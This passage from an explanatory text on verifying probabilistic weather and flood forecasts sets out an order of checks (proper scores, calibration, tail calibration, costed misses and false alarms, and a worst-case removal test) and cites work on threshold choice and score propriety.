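Pooling several places gives more events, but the choice of threshold then matters. Taggart and colleagues used the same rain thresholds across New South Wales, so the wetter northeast had more influence on the average. To compare forecasts across a region, they recommend thresholds that make each warning level equally common everywhere.

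### An order of checks

A service should choose its thresholds, weights and scores before it looks at the results. It can then start with the checks that use the most data.

1. Compare the average proper score over every case, using the same cases for each system. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which express a score relative to a reference forecast, are generally improper even if the original score is proper. Nor should a service expect one score to have every desirable property. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score that averages the losses of individual forecasts can also give every constant forecast the same expected result. They consider propriety more important.

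2. Check calibration by grouping cases according to the stated probability. A good average score doesn't guarantee calibration, because a forecast can make up for poor calibration by being more informative.

3. Check tail calibration, because forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes. As in the penalty that Wessel and colleagues used for training, this covers both the frequency and the severity of extremes. If the stated probabilities of a flood add up to 2.5 and five floods come, the forecasts look too low by half. But if the probabilities were all small and the floods independent, five or more would still happen by chance about 11% of the time.

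4. Count the misses and false alarms at the probability where the service would actually warn, and multiply them by their costs. This can reveal a failure that the average score hides, as with the TailWeather correction, which reduced wind errors but made the detection of extremes worse. The service should publish the counts as well as the total, so that users with different costs can do their own calculation.

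5. Remove the worst case from every system's record and repeat the comparison. With a strongly convex generator and heavy-tailed errors, one case can dominate even a long record. If the ranking changes, the service should report both results and investigate that case, starting with whether the observation was correct.
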